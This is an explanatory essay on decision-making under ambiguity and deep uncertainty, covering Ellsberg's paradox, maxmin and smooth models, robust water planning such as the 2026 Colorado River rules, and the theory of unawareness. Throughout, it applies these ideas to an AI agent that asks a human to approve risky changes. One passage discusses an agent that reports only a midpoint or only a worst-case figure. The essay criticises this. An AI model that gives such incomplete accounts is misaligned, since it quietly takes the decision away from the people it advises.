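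Any ρ below 1 gives the same ranking, but the gaps between the values of the bets shrink as confidence grows. If the person sees a sample from the urn and ρ rises to three quarters, the bet on black is worth $25 and the bet on red or yellow $58.3. At ρ = 1 the person follows Savage. With equal weights, a bet on the unknown urn in the first problem is worth $25, so the person would choose Urn II even if it held 26 red balls. Ellsberg found that many people would still choose Urn II with 49 balls of their colour, and that they switch to the unknown urn at some point as that number falls.

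Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this counts the worst case twice. The best estimate already gives every bad possibility its proper weight, the objector says, so the person should use it without further worry. Ellsberg's cautious person replies that they know how little evidence the estimate rests on. They would act on it if the stakes were low, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they might expect to lose "without being unreasonable". I think this part of the paper holds up best because it doesn't depend on the urns.

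Ellsberg recognised that the rule favours familiar courses of action. People usually think they know the odds of carrying on as before, so a new course looks more ambiguous even when the best estimate of its outcome is just as good. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive, since people can overlook "treacherous possibilities" in what they already do. For example, a manager who refuses to move a database keeps it on an old server, and there may be no good estimate of how likely that server is to fail either.

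Ellsberg did not think that everyone ought to be cautious. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, and he thought they might have similar reasons, such as considering the best expectation they could reasonably hold. In his 1962 doctoral thesis, he added a weight for the best case to the rule and suggested describing an unsure opinion by its lowest and highest probability.

### The maxmin model

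Ellsberg's rule was a formula without axioms behind it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied some in 1989 for a closely related model, maxmin expected utility. The person has a set C of probabilities and values an act f at

V(f) = min Σ p(s) U(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, as in Savage's formula, and the minimum is over all the probabilities p in C. They then choose the act with the highest value, so they maximise a minimum.

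If C contains every possible mix of black and yellow, the four bets are worth $33.3, $0, $33.3 and $66.7. The person values the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow as if all 60 were black. No single probability fits these choices because the urn can't match both descriptions.

C doesn't have to be that wide. If the person considers only chances of black between one sixth and one half, the values are $33.3, $16.7, $50 and $66.7, exactly what Ellsberg's rule gives with equal weights. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that his rule is a special case of maxmin. An observer therefore can't tell from these choices whether somebody is moderately cautious about a wide range of probabilities or extremely cautious about a narrow one. An adviser should keep the range separate from the caution, because if an agent widens its range to be safe, a cautious principal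 who then looks at the worst end is applying caution a second time.

Gilboa and Schmeidler kept most of the usual axioms and weakened the one about mixtures. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the player holds a bet on black or a bet on yellow. Each bet alone has a chance of winning anywhere from zero to two thirds. The mixture has a chance of exactly one third, whatever the urn contains, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. Someone who follows Savage and likes the two bets equally must like the mixture just as much. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow a person to like it more, since it is a hedge. But mixing two acts with the same sure payment hedges neither, so they require the person to rank the acts the same way after mixing.

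### The smooth model

Maxmin attends to a single probability in the set and ignores the rest, however implausible that one is. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual model in 2005. The person gives each possible probability p a weight μ(p), and values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(Σ p(s) U(f(s))).

The inner sum is the expected payoff if p is correct. The function φ then adjusts that payoff before the outer sum averages over the different p. If φ is a straight line, the result is an ordinary average and the person behaves as Savage's theory prescribes. If φ flattens out as payoffs rise, a gain in the good case doesn't fully offset an equal loss in the bad case, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

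Suppose a player thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. A bet on black has an expected payoff of $66.7 in the first case and $0 in the second. The square roots are 8.16 and 0, their average is 4.08, and squaring that gives a value of $16.7. A bet on red or yellow has expected payoffs of $33.3 and $100, and the same steps give a value of $62.2. The bets on red and on black or yellow keep their values of $33.3 and $66.7, so the player makes the usual choices, preferring red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow.

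Savage had rejected probabilities of probabilities because a person can always average them into one number. In the smooth model, the person applies φ before averaging, so the probabilities don't reduce to one number. The model also separates what someone believes (μ) from how much ambiguity bothers them (φ). However, somebody has to supply the weights. An agent that can't say whether the chance of harm is 2% or 14% may also be unable to say how likely each figure is, whereas maxmin requires only the range.

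Neither maxmin nor the smooth model describes everybody. Standard maxmin implies that a person may price the unknown urn lower but will price Halevy's other three urns the same, since their chances are all known. Only one of his 142 subjects did that, though requiring three identical prices is a demanding test. Most of the subjects who weren't neutral followed one of two patterns, which were about equally common. One pattern fits a version of the smooth model in which people also dislike known chances that come in two steps.

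### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with what has become the standard argument against ambiguity aversion. He said that someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, should also prefer a coin toss between the two bets they chose to a coin toss between the two they rejected.

| Ball drawn | Heads: bet on red. Tails: bet on black or yellow | Heads: bet on black. Tails: bet on red or yellow |
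|---|---|---|
| Red | Wins on heads | Wins on tails |
| Black | Wins on tails | Wins on heads |
| Yellow | Wins on tails | Wins on tails |

Whatever color is drawn, each column wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other. Raiffa wrote that "something must give" because both columns are 50% chances of $100, which leaves nobody a reason to prefer the first.

A defender of maxmin will reject the first step, which assumes that if each part of one mixture is better than the matching part of another, the whole must be better too. This fails when the parts hedge each other. To a person who considers every mix of balls possible, the two rejected bets are worth $0 and $33.3 separately, an average of $16.7. Together they are worth $50, because the mix of balls that is worst for one bet is best for the other. This answer is consistent but awkward, because once the coin has landed on heads, the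 player holds only a bet on black and no longer has the hedge.

Raiffa's coin argument is harder to apply to approval requests, because it relies on the player being able to bet on either side of the unknown. The economist K. R. W. Brewer similarly argued in 1963 that its force depends on whether people are free to bet on an event or its opposite. A manager can approve or refuse the database move, but usually can't place a bet that pays out if the billing system breaks. Tossing a coin between approving and refusing would halve the manager's exposure, but the chance of a clash would remain just as uncertain.

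### Refusing free information

The other main objection is that ambiguity aversion can lead people to turn down free information. For example, a maxmin player who considers every mix of black and yellow possible has to bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". They would choose "black or yellow", worth $66.7. Someone then offers to draw the ball before they bet and tell them whether it is yellow.

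If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Otherwise, the probability that it is red is between one third (if all 60 unknown balls are black) and one (if none are), and the probability that it is black is between zero and two thirds. The player judges each bet by its worst case, so they will switch to red or yellow. Before they hear the answer, though, accepting the offer amounts to choosing red or yellow, which they value at only $33.3. So they would refuse the information, and would even pay up to $33.3 not to hear it. Someone who assigns a single probability to each outcome never has this problem, because the choice they would make after each answer is the one they would have planned.

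One reply is that the player can decide in advance to stay with black or yellow whatever they hear. The information then does no harm, but the player has to stick to a plan they would no longer choose. Another reply is to restrict which sets of probabilities a person may have, so that plans and later choices always agree. For this urn, that would mean combining the lowest chance of yellow with the highest chance of red among the other balls, which allows for an urn in which every ball is red. The player knows that exactly 30 are red, and it seems wrong to give up a known fact for the sake of consistency.

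A better reply is that information harms a maxmin player only when it is partial and turns a known chance into an unknown one. A player who was told the number of black balls could bet on red or yellow if there were fewer than 30 and on black or yellow otherwise, and would always have at least a two-thirds chance of winning. In general, learning the true probabilities or the outcome itself can't make a maxmin player worse off. Most of what an agent could check before acting, such as whether a change works on a copy of the system, seems closer to counting the balls. The charge therefore doesn't justify skipping such checks, though it still counts against maxmin as a complete theory of rational choice.

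### What a midpoint decides for the principal

Suppose an agent asks the owner of an online shop to approve replacing the software that takes card payments. The new software saves $1,000 in fees. If it fails during the weekend sale, the shop loses $10,000. The evidence supports a chance of failure anywhere between 2% and 14%, and the agent has no reason to favor either end of that range, so its best estimate is the midpoint, 8%.

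On average, approving gains $200 at 8% and loses $400 at 14%. An owner who applies Ellsberg's rule with a confidence of three quarters values approval at $50 and approves, while an owner with a confidence of one half values it at minus $100 and refuses. They have the same evidence and the same money at stake, and disagree only about how far to rely on an estimate that both know is shaky. None of the arguments above shows that either is unreasonable.

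If the agent reports only "8%", both owners will approve, even though the second has not changed their mind. The agent has in effect set the second owner's confidence to 1, and that owner can't notice, because 8% from thousands of past installations would look exactly the same. If the agent reports only "14%" to be safe, it takes the decision away from the first owner instead.

A follower of Savage might answer that the second owner is making a mistake and that the agent does them a favour by hiding the range. Halevy's results suggest that some owners may be mistaken, but the agent can explain the arithmetic and let them reconsider. Ellsberg did this with his colleagues, and several of them kept their choice after thinking it over.

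Reporting only the midpoint of a range does little harm when every value in the range favours the same decision. The owner breaks even at a 10% chance of failure, so a range of 2% to 6% favours approval throughout, as does its midpoint of 4%. Reporting only the midpoint also does less harm for small, frequent requests, because errors can average out, as with Knight's champagne bottles, unless the agent is too optimistic about all of them.

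## Planning under deep uncertainty, 1993 to 2026

An agent that puts the chance of failure between 2% and 14% needs a basis for both numbers. People who plan reservoirs, flood defences and climate policy often have no basis for such a range, because what they build lasts for decades and experts disagree about how rainfall, population and technology will change in that time. Since the 1990s, many of these planners have looked for the futures in which a plan would fail instead of trying to predict the most likely one.

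### Why planners gave up on the most likely future

Long-range forecasts have often been badly wrong. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) describes projections made in the 1970s of US energy use in 2000. Analysts assumed that a century-old link between economic output and energy use would continue, and nearly all the projections were far too high because the 1973 oil shock pushed people to use energy more efficiently. Short-range forecasters can be overconfident too. Each year from 1993 to 2010, American economists gave a range they were 90% confident would contain the next year's economic growth. Growth fell outside the range in 6 of the 18 years, compared with the 2 or so misses expected at that confidence level.

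Climate models sometimes contradict each other. For Ghana, one projects 20% more rain by the end of this century and another 30% less. A water manager who averages the two will plan for a 5% fall, which neither model projects.

The alternative grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation, Ellsberg's old employer. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's computer war modellers to predict how the conflict would go. The modellers refused, saying that their models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. In 1993 Steven Bankes answered that when nobody can show that a model is accurate, analysts can still run it many times with different assumptions and look for conclusions that hold across the runs. He called this exploratory modelling.

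### What makes uncertainty deep

In 2003 Bankes, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects the forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the main variables in that model, and the value of the possible outcomes.

All three can cause trouble in the database move. Two engineers may disagree about whether the billing system reads from the old server, which is a dispute about the model. They may agree that it does but have no idea how likely the billing system is to break. The sales manager may think an hour without billing would be a disaster, while the finance manager thinks it would be a nuisance.

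Kalra and colleagues treat deep uncertainty as another name for Knight's uncertainty, but only the part about probabilities really matches his. The disagreement about value isn't a gap in knowledge about the world. An agent could study the billing system for a week and still not know how much an hour's outage matters, because the company has to decide that.

In 2003, Warren Walker and colleagues proposed a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance, with four levels in between. Planners now often split the fourth level in two.

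| Level | What people know | Example | Kind of unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They are not quite certain, but see no need to measure the doubt | Whether the post will come today | Risk, usually small |
| 2 | The possible futures and their probabilities | Which supermarket queue will move fastest | Risk |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether to keep an umbrella in the car | Knightian uncertainty |
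| 4a | Many plausible futures, and rival accounts of how the system works | Rainfall in Ghana in 2090 | Knightian uncertainty |
| 4b | Only that they do not know | None possible | Ignorance, with awareness of unawareness |
| Total ignorance | Not even that | None possible | Ignorance, without awareness of it |

One project can involve several levels of uncertainty at once. Planners may have good probabilities for the price of concrete, a few scenarios for population, and no agreement about how much a wetland is worth.

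The planning methods that followed are mostly for level 4a. Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology writes in *Managing deep uncertainty* (i2Insights, 2017) that people under deep uncertainty can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood. A computer can test a plan against thousands of listed futures, but not against one that is missing from the list. Economists model that problem separately.

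### Robust decision making, step by step

A robust plan does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, demonstrate robust decision making, a method for finding such plans. Kalra and colleagues describe how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used it.

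The agency and its analysts began by agreeing on a goal, a list of things they were unsure of, the options and a computer model to connect them. The goal was a reliable water supply at a low total cost, including the cost of buying water during shortages. Climate was one of the unknowns. Results from 21 climate models, scaled down to the region, ranged from 19% less winter rain and snow to 8% more.

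Next, the analysts tested the agency's existing plan against 200 futures, each a set of assumptions about the climate, the local economy, the agency's ability to carry out its plan, and costs. The plan was unacceptably expensive in 120 of those futures.

They then looked for what those bad futures had in common. The plan did worst in futures with a drier climate, less water available to import and less rain soaking through to the groundwater. The agency could now describe its problem without knowing how likely it was.

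The agency proposed eight additions to the plan, such as recycling storm water and storing water from wet years. Every combination the analysts tested lowered the cost and made the plan less vulnerable. The managers compared how much protection each version gave with how hard it would be to carry out. They chose to expand recycling and storage soon and to keep the rest of the plan open to change. The number of high-cost futures fell from 120 to 25.

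Kalra and colleagues add that ratepayers who doubted climate change came to support the plan. This makes sense, because someone who thinks a dry future is unlikely can still agree that the plan would fail in one. However, Lempert, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the method. The fall from 120 to 25 is also a model result, and nobody yet knows which future the agency will face.

Analysts have to decide what counts as doing well. One common measure is regret, the gap between a plan's score in some future and the best score that any available plan could have achieved there:

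regret of plan a in future f = (best score of any plan in f) − (score of a in f).

In an invented example from Kalra and colleagues, a local government has three plans for managing a forested river valley. The first is the best if the future resembles the past. In a future with more rain and more demand for timber, it scores −2 and the best plan scores 3, so its regret, the gap between the two scores, is 5. Neither of the other plans has a regret above 1 in any of the four futures, which makes them safer choices for someone who can't tell which future is coming. Robustness can also be measured by the share of futures in which a plan meets a fixed target, which is simpler to explain. Different measures can rank the same plans differently, so an adviser who calls a plan "robust" should say which measure they used.

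### The Colorado River rules of 2026

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the south-western United States and north-western Mexico, and the rules for running its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), from the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dams, compares six sets of replacement rules. The Bureau has funded research into predicting the river's flow since 2004, but the predictions have improved only modestly. The Bureau partly blames its earlier use of risk percentages for leaving the reservoirs too little protected against the drought that began in 2000.

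A risk percentage is the share of simulated futures in which something goes wrong, and it depends heavily on which futures the analysts simulate. They get a different figure if they draw on the past 30 years than if they assume the river will keep shrinking. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) gives this dependence as the reason for changing its method to decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Scientists don't agree on which set of futures is right, so nobody can have much confidence in any one percentage.

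For the draft published in January 2026, the Bureau's analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which made 1,200 futures. They included droughts worse than any on record. They tested, among other things, whether each plan kept Lake Powell's surface above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may struggle to release enough water downstream.

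The analysts then used an algorithm to find what distinguished the futures in which a plan passed from those in which it failed. River flow is the main influence on how the plans perform, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), so they described each future by 15 statistics, such as its driest single year and its driest ten years. For each statistic, the algorithm searched for a cut-off such that the plan passed in about 90% of the futures on the safe side, so being on the safe side did not guarantee a pass. The analysts kept the statistic that best predicted failure.

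The July report gives cut-offs for Lake Powell as ten-year average flows. Flows and cuts here are in millions of acre-feet a year (a million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres).

| Plan | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, 2027 to 2039 | Average flow at or below which it is likely to fall lower, 2027 to 2036 | Ten-year periods since 1906 that were this dry | Largest planned cut in deliveries |
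|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 19.6 | 111 of 111 | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 11.9 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 12.5 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Preferred | 58% | 10.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 9.3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 8.1 | 0 | 4.0 |

The cut-offs are easier to interpret than the percentages. Under No Action, the lake would be likely to fall too low even if the next ten years were as wet as any ten on record. Under the Supply Driven plan, it would be likely to fall too low in conditions that have occurred nine times, seven of them in periods ending since 2000. The Preferred plan should keep the lake high enough unless the river runs about 15% lower than in its driest recorded decade, which averaged 11.8.

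The two measures can also rank plans differently. Basic Coordination passes in fewer futures than the Supply Driven plan but can withstand a drier decade. The percentages cover three more years than the cut-offs, which may explain some of the difference, but anyone shown only one column would get the wrong idea of how the plans compare.

### Failure conditions and warning signs

People can track the river against a cut-off such as 10.1. The Bureau expects the ten years to 2026 to average about 11.5, which would make them the driest on record. The river is therefore moving towards the conditions in which the Preferred plan fails, though the expected average is still some way above the cut-off.

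A ten-year average would be slow to show a problem, so the plan ties action to forecasts of Lake Powell's level. If the lake looks likely to drop below 3,525 feet, the Bureau can release extra water from reservoirs upstream. If it looks likely to drop below 3,500 feet, officials must consult on further steps. The Interior Department (2026) adopted the plan on August 21 as a ten-year framework, with detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 only. The Bureau expects to write new rules every two years.

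In what Kwakkel calls adaptive planning, people decide in advance which signals to monitor and what they will do when one appears. An agent could usefully report on the database move in the same way, even with no idea how likely a billing clash is. It could say that the move will fail if the billing system looks for the old server at a fixed address, that the first sign would be payments timing out, and that it would switch back if this happened.

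Planners can also report how wrong an estimate can be before the plan fails. Kalra and colleagues describe a Californian water district that supplies 75,000 people on the island of Alameda through four pipelines, all of which an earthquake could damage. The district uses a method called info-gap to ask how far off its estimates of repair time could be before a broken pipeline stayed out of service too long. The owner of the shop replacing its payment software would surely want to know that an error of two percentage points in the best estimate would reverse the decision.

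### Whether likelihood comes back in

Someone has to choose the futures, and the choice affects the results. For someone who thinks every future in the set is equally likely, the share in which a plan passes is its probability of success. Suppose the Bureau had doubled the set by adding wet futures, and the Preferred plan had passed in all of them. Its score would have risen from 58% to 79%, although nothing about the river had changed. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss whether robust planning implicitly relies on probabilities in this way.

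The Bureau's own reports show how easily these percentages can be mistaken for probabilities. The January draft says that they are for comparing plans and are not chances of success, but the July report's summary of effects says, "The higher the percentage, the more likely Lake Powell will remain above" the level needed for generating power.

Cut-offs are a partial answer, because adding wet futures to the set shouldn't much change the flow at which a plan fails. They can also settle some comparisons without probabilities. If one plan fails at flows below 8.1 and another at flows below 10.1, the first should succeed wherever the second does, at least for Lake Powell. Cut-offs can't settle the comparison when two plans fail in different circumstances, such as one in drought and the other in floods.

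Planners can also wait to estimate likelihoods until they know which ones matter. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives an example based on Boston's reservoirs, where the goal is at least a 95% chance of meeting the city's full demand for water in any year. Analysts work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that goal, and so divide all possible climates into "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then have to judge only how likely the climate is to be "Too Dry", which they can probably do better than they can forecast rainfall in detail. But as Helgeson points out, "Too Dry" covers everything from a narrow miss to a very bad one.

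Planners for the Great Lakes first identified the climates that would produce unacceptable lake levels, and only then asked how plausible those climates were. They expressed plausibility as a range based on climate models, historical records and expert opinion, and board members could give more weight to the sources they trusted. Even the two best plans failed in some quite plausible climates, so the board also recommended regular adjustments.

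So the objection is correct that judgements of likelihood are still needed, but they now concern a narrower question that the person deciding can see and dispute. The Bureau, for example, calls its Preferred plan "reasonably unlikely" to fail in the next ten years because conditions dry enough to make it fail have never occurred. Readers who notice that the Bureau also expects a drier future may think this too optimistic, and they have the figures to challenge it.

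### The price of robustness

Protecting against bad futures can mean giving up water in good ones. Arizona, California and Nevada normally share 7.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year. The plan that passes in 94% of futures allows cuts of up to 4.0 million, including assumed reductions for Mexico, while No Action allows at most 0.6 million. The largest cut is only a rough measure of how much water a plan takes away. The Preferred plan has a higher maximum than Enhanced Coordination, but the Bureau reports smaller cuts on average. Even the three most protective plans leave Lake Mead below its critical level about half the time or more if the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year.

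Mogensen and Thorstad also question whether people should settle for a good enough plan when they could look for the best one. Under a pass mark, a plan that misses by an inch fails just as much as one that misses by 50 feet. This is reasonable when the mark is close to a physical limit, such as the level at which a dam stops generating power, but harder to defend when someone has picked a round number.

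Kalra and colleagues accept that the robust option isn't always the best one. They compare a crop that gives a steady yield in any weather with one that yields more in normal years but fails in bad ones. A farmer with insurance or savings may do best with the higher-yielding crop, while a farmer who would be ruined by a few bad harvests should plant the steady one.

Robustness can also be cheap if people plan for it early. In 2008 Copenhagen's water managers designed new drains for 70% more runoff than the city had at the time, because enlarging a pipe costs little during construction and a lot afterwards. A government can also build a small dam that can be extended later. For an agent, the equivalent might be keeping the old server running for a week after the move, which could cost far less than finding out how likely a billing clash is.

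### When the advice comes from an AI system

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI advice. Much of the research on AI advice aims at trust calibration, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves. A typical experiment varies an AI system's accuracy and measures how often people follow its recommendations. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this approach only makes sense when the options, goals and possible outcomes are already settled.

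Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That is true, so the hiker is right to trust the tool on that point. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. An experiment that scored only whether people accepted correct answers would count this as a success. Nothing in the exchange led the hiker to consider waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling someone with more experience.

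Benk and Sokol give three reasons why the measurement fails. It requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, and many real decisions don't have one. That answer must stay the same, but a conversation with an AI system can change what the person wants. The measurement also requires a fixed list of options, but drawing up the list may be the hardest part of the decision. They suggest that AI systems could help at three levels: choosing among options, choosing how to decide, and working out the goals and options.

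The hiker example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because someone could count injuries on both paths in wet weather. The tool's main fault is therefore that it answered the wrong question, and that fault also matters for approval requests. A manager asked "Move the database tonight?" is offered only yes or no, and even one who judges the agent's accuracy correctly may never think of moving a copy first. Benk and Sokol present no experiment, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant. When an agent makes a checkable claim, such as how much disk space is free, it is still useful to know how often such claims are true.

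*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for decisions that have disputed goals and slow feedback and are hard to reverse. It centers on load-bearing premises, the claims that an action depends on. RAND planners used a similar idea for the US Army in 1993, when they searched written plans for assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved false. In the 2026 design, a record outside the language model marks each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks an important action until every load-bearing premise is committed, meaning that it has met the expert's standard of evidence. The expert can override the block, but the system logs that they accepted the risk.

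In one example, a physics teacher wants a student to score 80% on practice drills about Newton's third law before moving on. The student scores 85% but can't explain why the two forces are equal or apply the idea to swimming. The plan's load-bearing premise is that a good drill score shows understanding. The assistant marks this premise as contested and suggests a short test in which the student explains the law. If the student fails, the teacher changes the lesson instead of moving on.

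Jain and colleagues haven't yet tested the design. They predict that people using it would make equally good decisions faster, which seems optimistic for a system that interrupts them for evidence, although it does so only for premises that could change the decision. A bigger limitation is that the block works only for premises that somebody has written down. The deletion at PocketOS depended on an unwritten premise, that the backups were stored elsewhere.

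## The theory of unawareness, 1998 to 2026

Nobody can give a probability to a premise that has never occurred to them. A vague probability is no substitute, because a very wide range makes a cautious person hold back where ignorance would let them go ahead. The same database move saves $5,000 but could cause a $50,000 clash with the billing system. An agent that has thought of the clash but has no idea how likely it is can report a range from 0% to 100%. A manager who judges actions by their worst expected result, as in the maxmin model, then values the move at minus $45,000 and refuses. If nobody has thought of the clash, the same manager values the move at $5,000 and approves.

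Economists call this kind of ignorance unawareness. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) describes three forms of it. People can be unaware of an action, such as modern fracking before the late 1990s, or of a consequence, such as AIDS before the early 1980s. They can also know of an action and a consequence without connecting them, as with American football and the brain disease CTE before the late 2000s. The billing clash resembles the football example, because most managers know that companies move databases and that billing systems break.

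### The impossibility result of 1998

Economists usually describe what a person knows with a list of possible states of the world. In any given state, the person can rule out some of the others, and they know a claim if it is true in every state they can't rule out. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything, provided that unawareness has three properties that seem hard to deny. For a manager who is unaware of the billing clash, these are:

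- The manager doesn't know about the clash, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- The manager can't know that they are unaware of the clash, because they would need to have the clash in mind to know this.
- The manager is also unaware of being unaware of the clash.

Write E for the clash, K for "the manager knows", U for "the manager is unaware of", ¬ for "not" and S for the full list of states. The proof then takes one line:

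U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Each term stands for the states in which a claim is true, and ⊆ means that every state on the left is also on the right. If the manager is unaware of the clash, they are also unaware of their own unawareness, so they don't know the claim "the manager doesn't know that they are unaware of the clash". But that claim is true in every state, because nobody can know that they are unaware of the clash. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so the manager would have to both know the claim and not know it. There is therefore no state in which the manager is unaware of the clash (∅ is the empty set).

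Dropping the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state doesn't help much. It is the obvious assumption to question, because it implies that the manager knows something about a clash they have never considered. But Dekel and colleagues also showed that if people know whatever follows from what they know, somebody who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. Some philosophers have replied that "aware" has several meanings and that standard models can represent some of them. But if a program stores an agent's knowledge as a fixed list of outcomes with probabilities, no choice of probabilities will represent an outcome missing from the list.

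Later models avoid the contradiction by separating what is true from what a person can think about. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already proposed giving each person a list of the sentences they are aware of. They explicitly know a sentence only if it is on their list. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several lists of states, each written in a different vocabulary. A state in the manager's list specifies only whether the copy succeeds. A state in an engineer's list also specifies whether the billing system keeps working, so each of the manager's two states corresponds to two of the engineer's. "The manager is unaware of the clash" is true or false in the engineer's states but has no meaning in the manager's, so the manager doesn't have to know anything about it. The engineer can still reason about what the manager hasn't thought of, and an agent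 that knows more than its principal is in the same position.

### Making room for a new outcome

When people discover an outcome they hadn't considered, they have to revise their probabilities. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, doesn't cover this case because it updates an outcome's earlier probability, and the new outcome had none. Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* (final version 2013) that the probabilities of the old outcomes should keep the same ratios to one another.

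Suppose an agent thinks that the database move has a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of ending in a failed copy. It then discovers the billing clash and gives it a probability of 0.2. The two old outcomes now share the remaining 0.8. Their ratio should stay nine to one, so their probabilities become 0.72 and 0.08. In general, if new outcomes receive a total probability of δ, each old probability p becomes (1 − δ)p.

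The name comes from reversing ordinary Bayesian learning, which rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. Here, a discovery adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones. If the agent later ruled out the clash, its probabilities would return to 0.9 and 0.1 by Bayes's rule.

Karni and Vierø build their states from actions and consequences. Each state specifies what every action would lead to, so two actions with two possible consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight, because each of the four original states splits in two according to what the new action would do. The probability ratios between the original states then hold between the pairs that replace them.

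The argument for the rule resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. If two plans have the same results in all the newly discovered states, the discovery is no reason to change which plan one prefers. This is persuasive when the discovery has no bearing on the old outcomes. But suppose the agent finds the billing clash because the database is a much older version than anyone thought. A failed copy would then also be more likely, so the agent should give up the nine-to-one ratio.

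*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) covers the extreme case in which a discovery rules out an old possibility. An injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives a 50% chance of competing next month, and that competing so soon is impossible without it. The athlete then learns the drug is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation, so competing next month is now impossible either way, and some people who take it never compete again. The revised rule keeps the probability ratios only among old outcomes that remain possible. Only one does here, so the rule has no ratio to keep.

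The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get. Karni and Vierø answer that Savage's theory doesn't determine anybody's first probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the 0.2 is the figure the manager most needs. Chakravarty and colleagues show that once someone supplies that figure, the rest of the probabilities can be determined by also assuming that the results of different actions are independent, like those of separate slot machines. Two changes to the same server often aren't independent, because a single fault can spoil both.

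### Testing the rule with urns

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people follow the rule. In the first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190 tokens. They estimated the chance of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a second urn, which held 15 balls with a new prize, and emptied it into the first. The new prize was worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. The students then estimated the chance of each of the three prizes.

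The true chances of the two original prizes were 40% and 60%. After the surprise added a third prize, the chances were 32%, 48% and 20%, so the ratio between the original two stayed at two to three. The experimenters ran two versions to avoid deceiving anyone. They told some students that the first urn contained exactly two prizes, and based those students' first payment on that urn alone. They warned the others that new balls might arrive at any time, and the surprise affected these students' first payment too.

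The average ratio between the two old estimates barely changed. In three of the four groups, it did not change significantly. In the fourth, 61 of 100 students shifted the ratio in the same direction, but mostly by very little. Only 68 of 343 students kept exactly the same ratio, so the rule describes the average better than it describes individuals. Keeping the ratio was also plainly correct here, because everyone could see that the old balls stayed in the urn. The experiment shows that people can apply the rule when it fits, but not that it usually fits.

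The students' estimates didn't have to add up to 100%, so anyone who suspected another prize could leave some probability unassigned. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students assigned all of it, including 182 of the 193 who had heard that new balls might arrive. This may have been reasonable for the urn as it then stood, since 20 draws had produced only two prizes. However, nobody had asked the students about a third prize.

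In the second experiment, 174 students at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated how many of the 100 marbles had each colour they had seen and, unlike in the first experiment, how many had colours they hadn't seen yet. The average estimate for unseen colours started high and fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of the students still expected another colour after the last draw. The ratios again showed no systematic change, although a button that filled in earlier answers may have encouraged students to leave their estimates unchanged. The two experiments differed in several ways, but together they suggest that people may allow for outcomes they haven't seen mainly when asked to.

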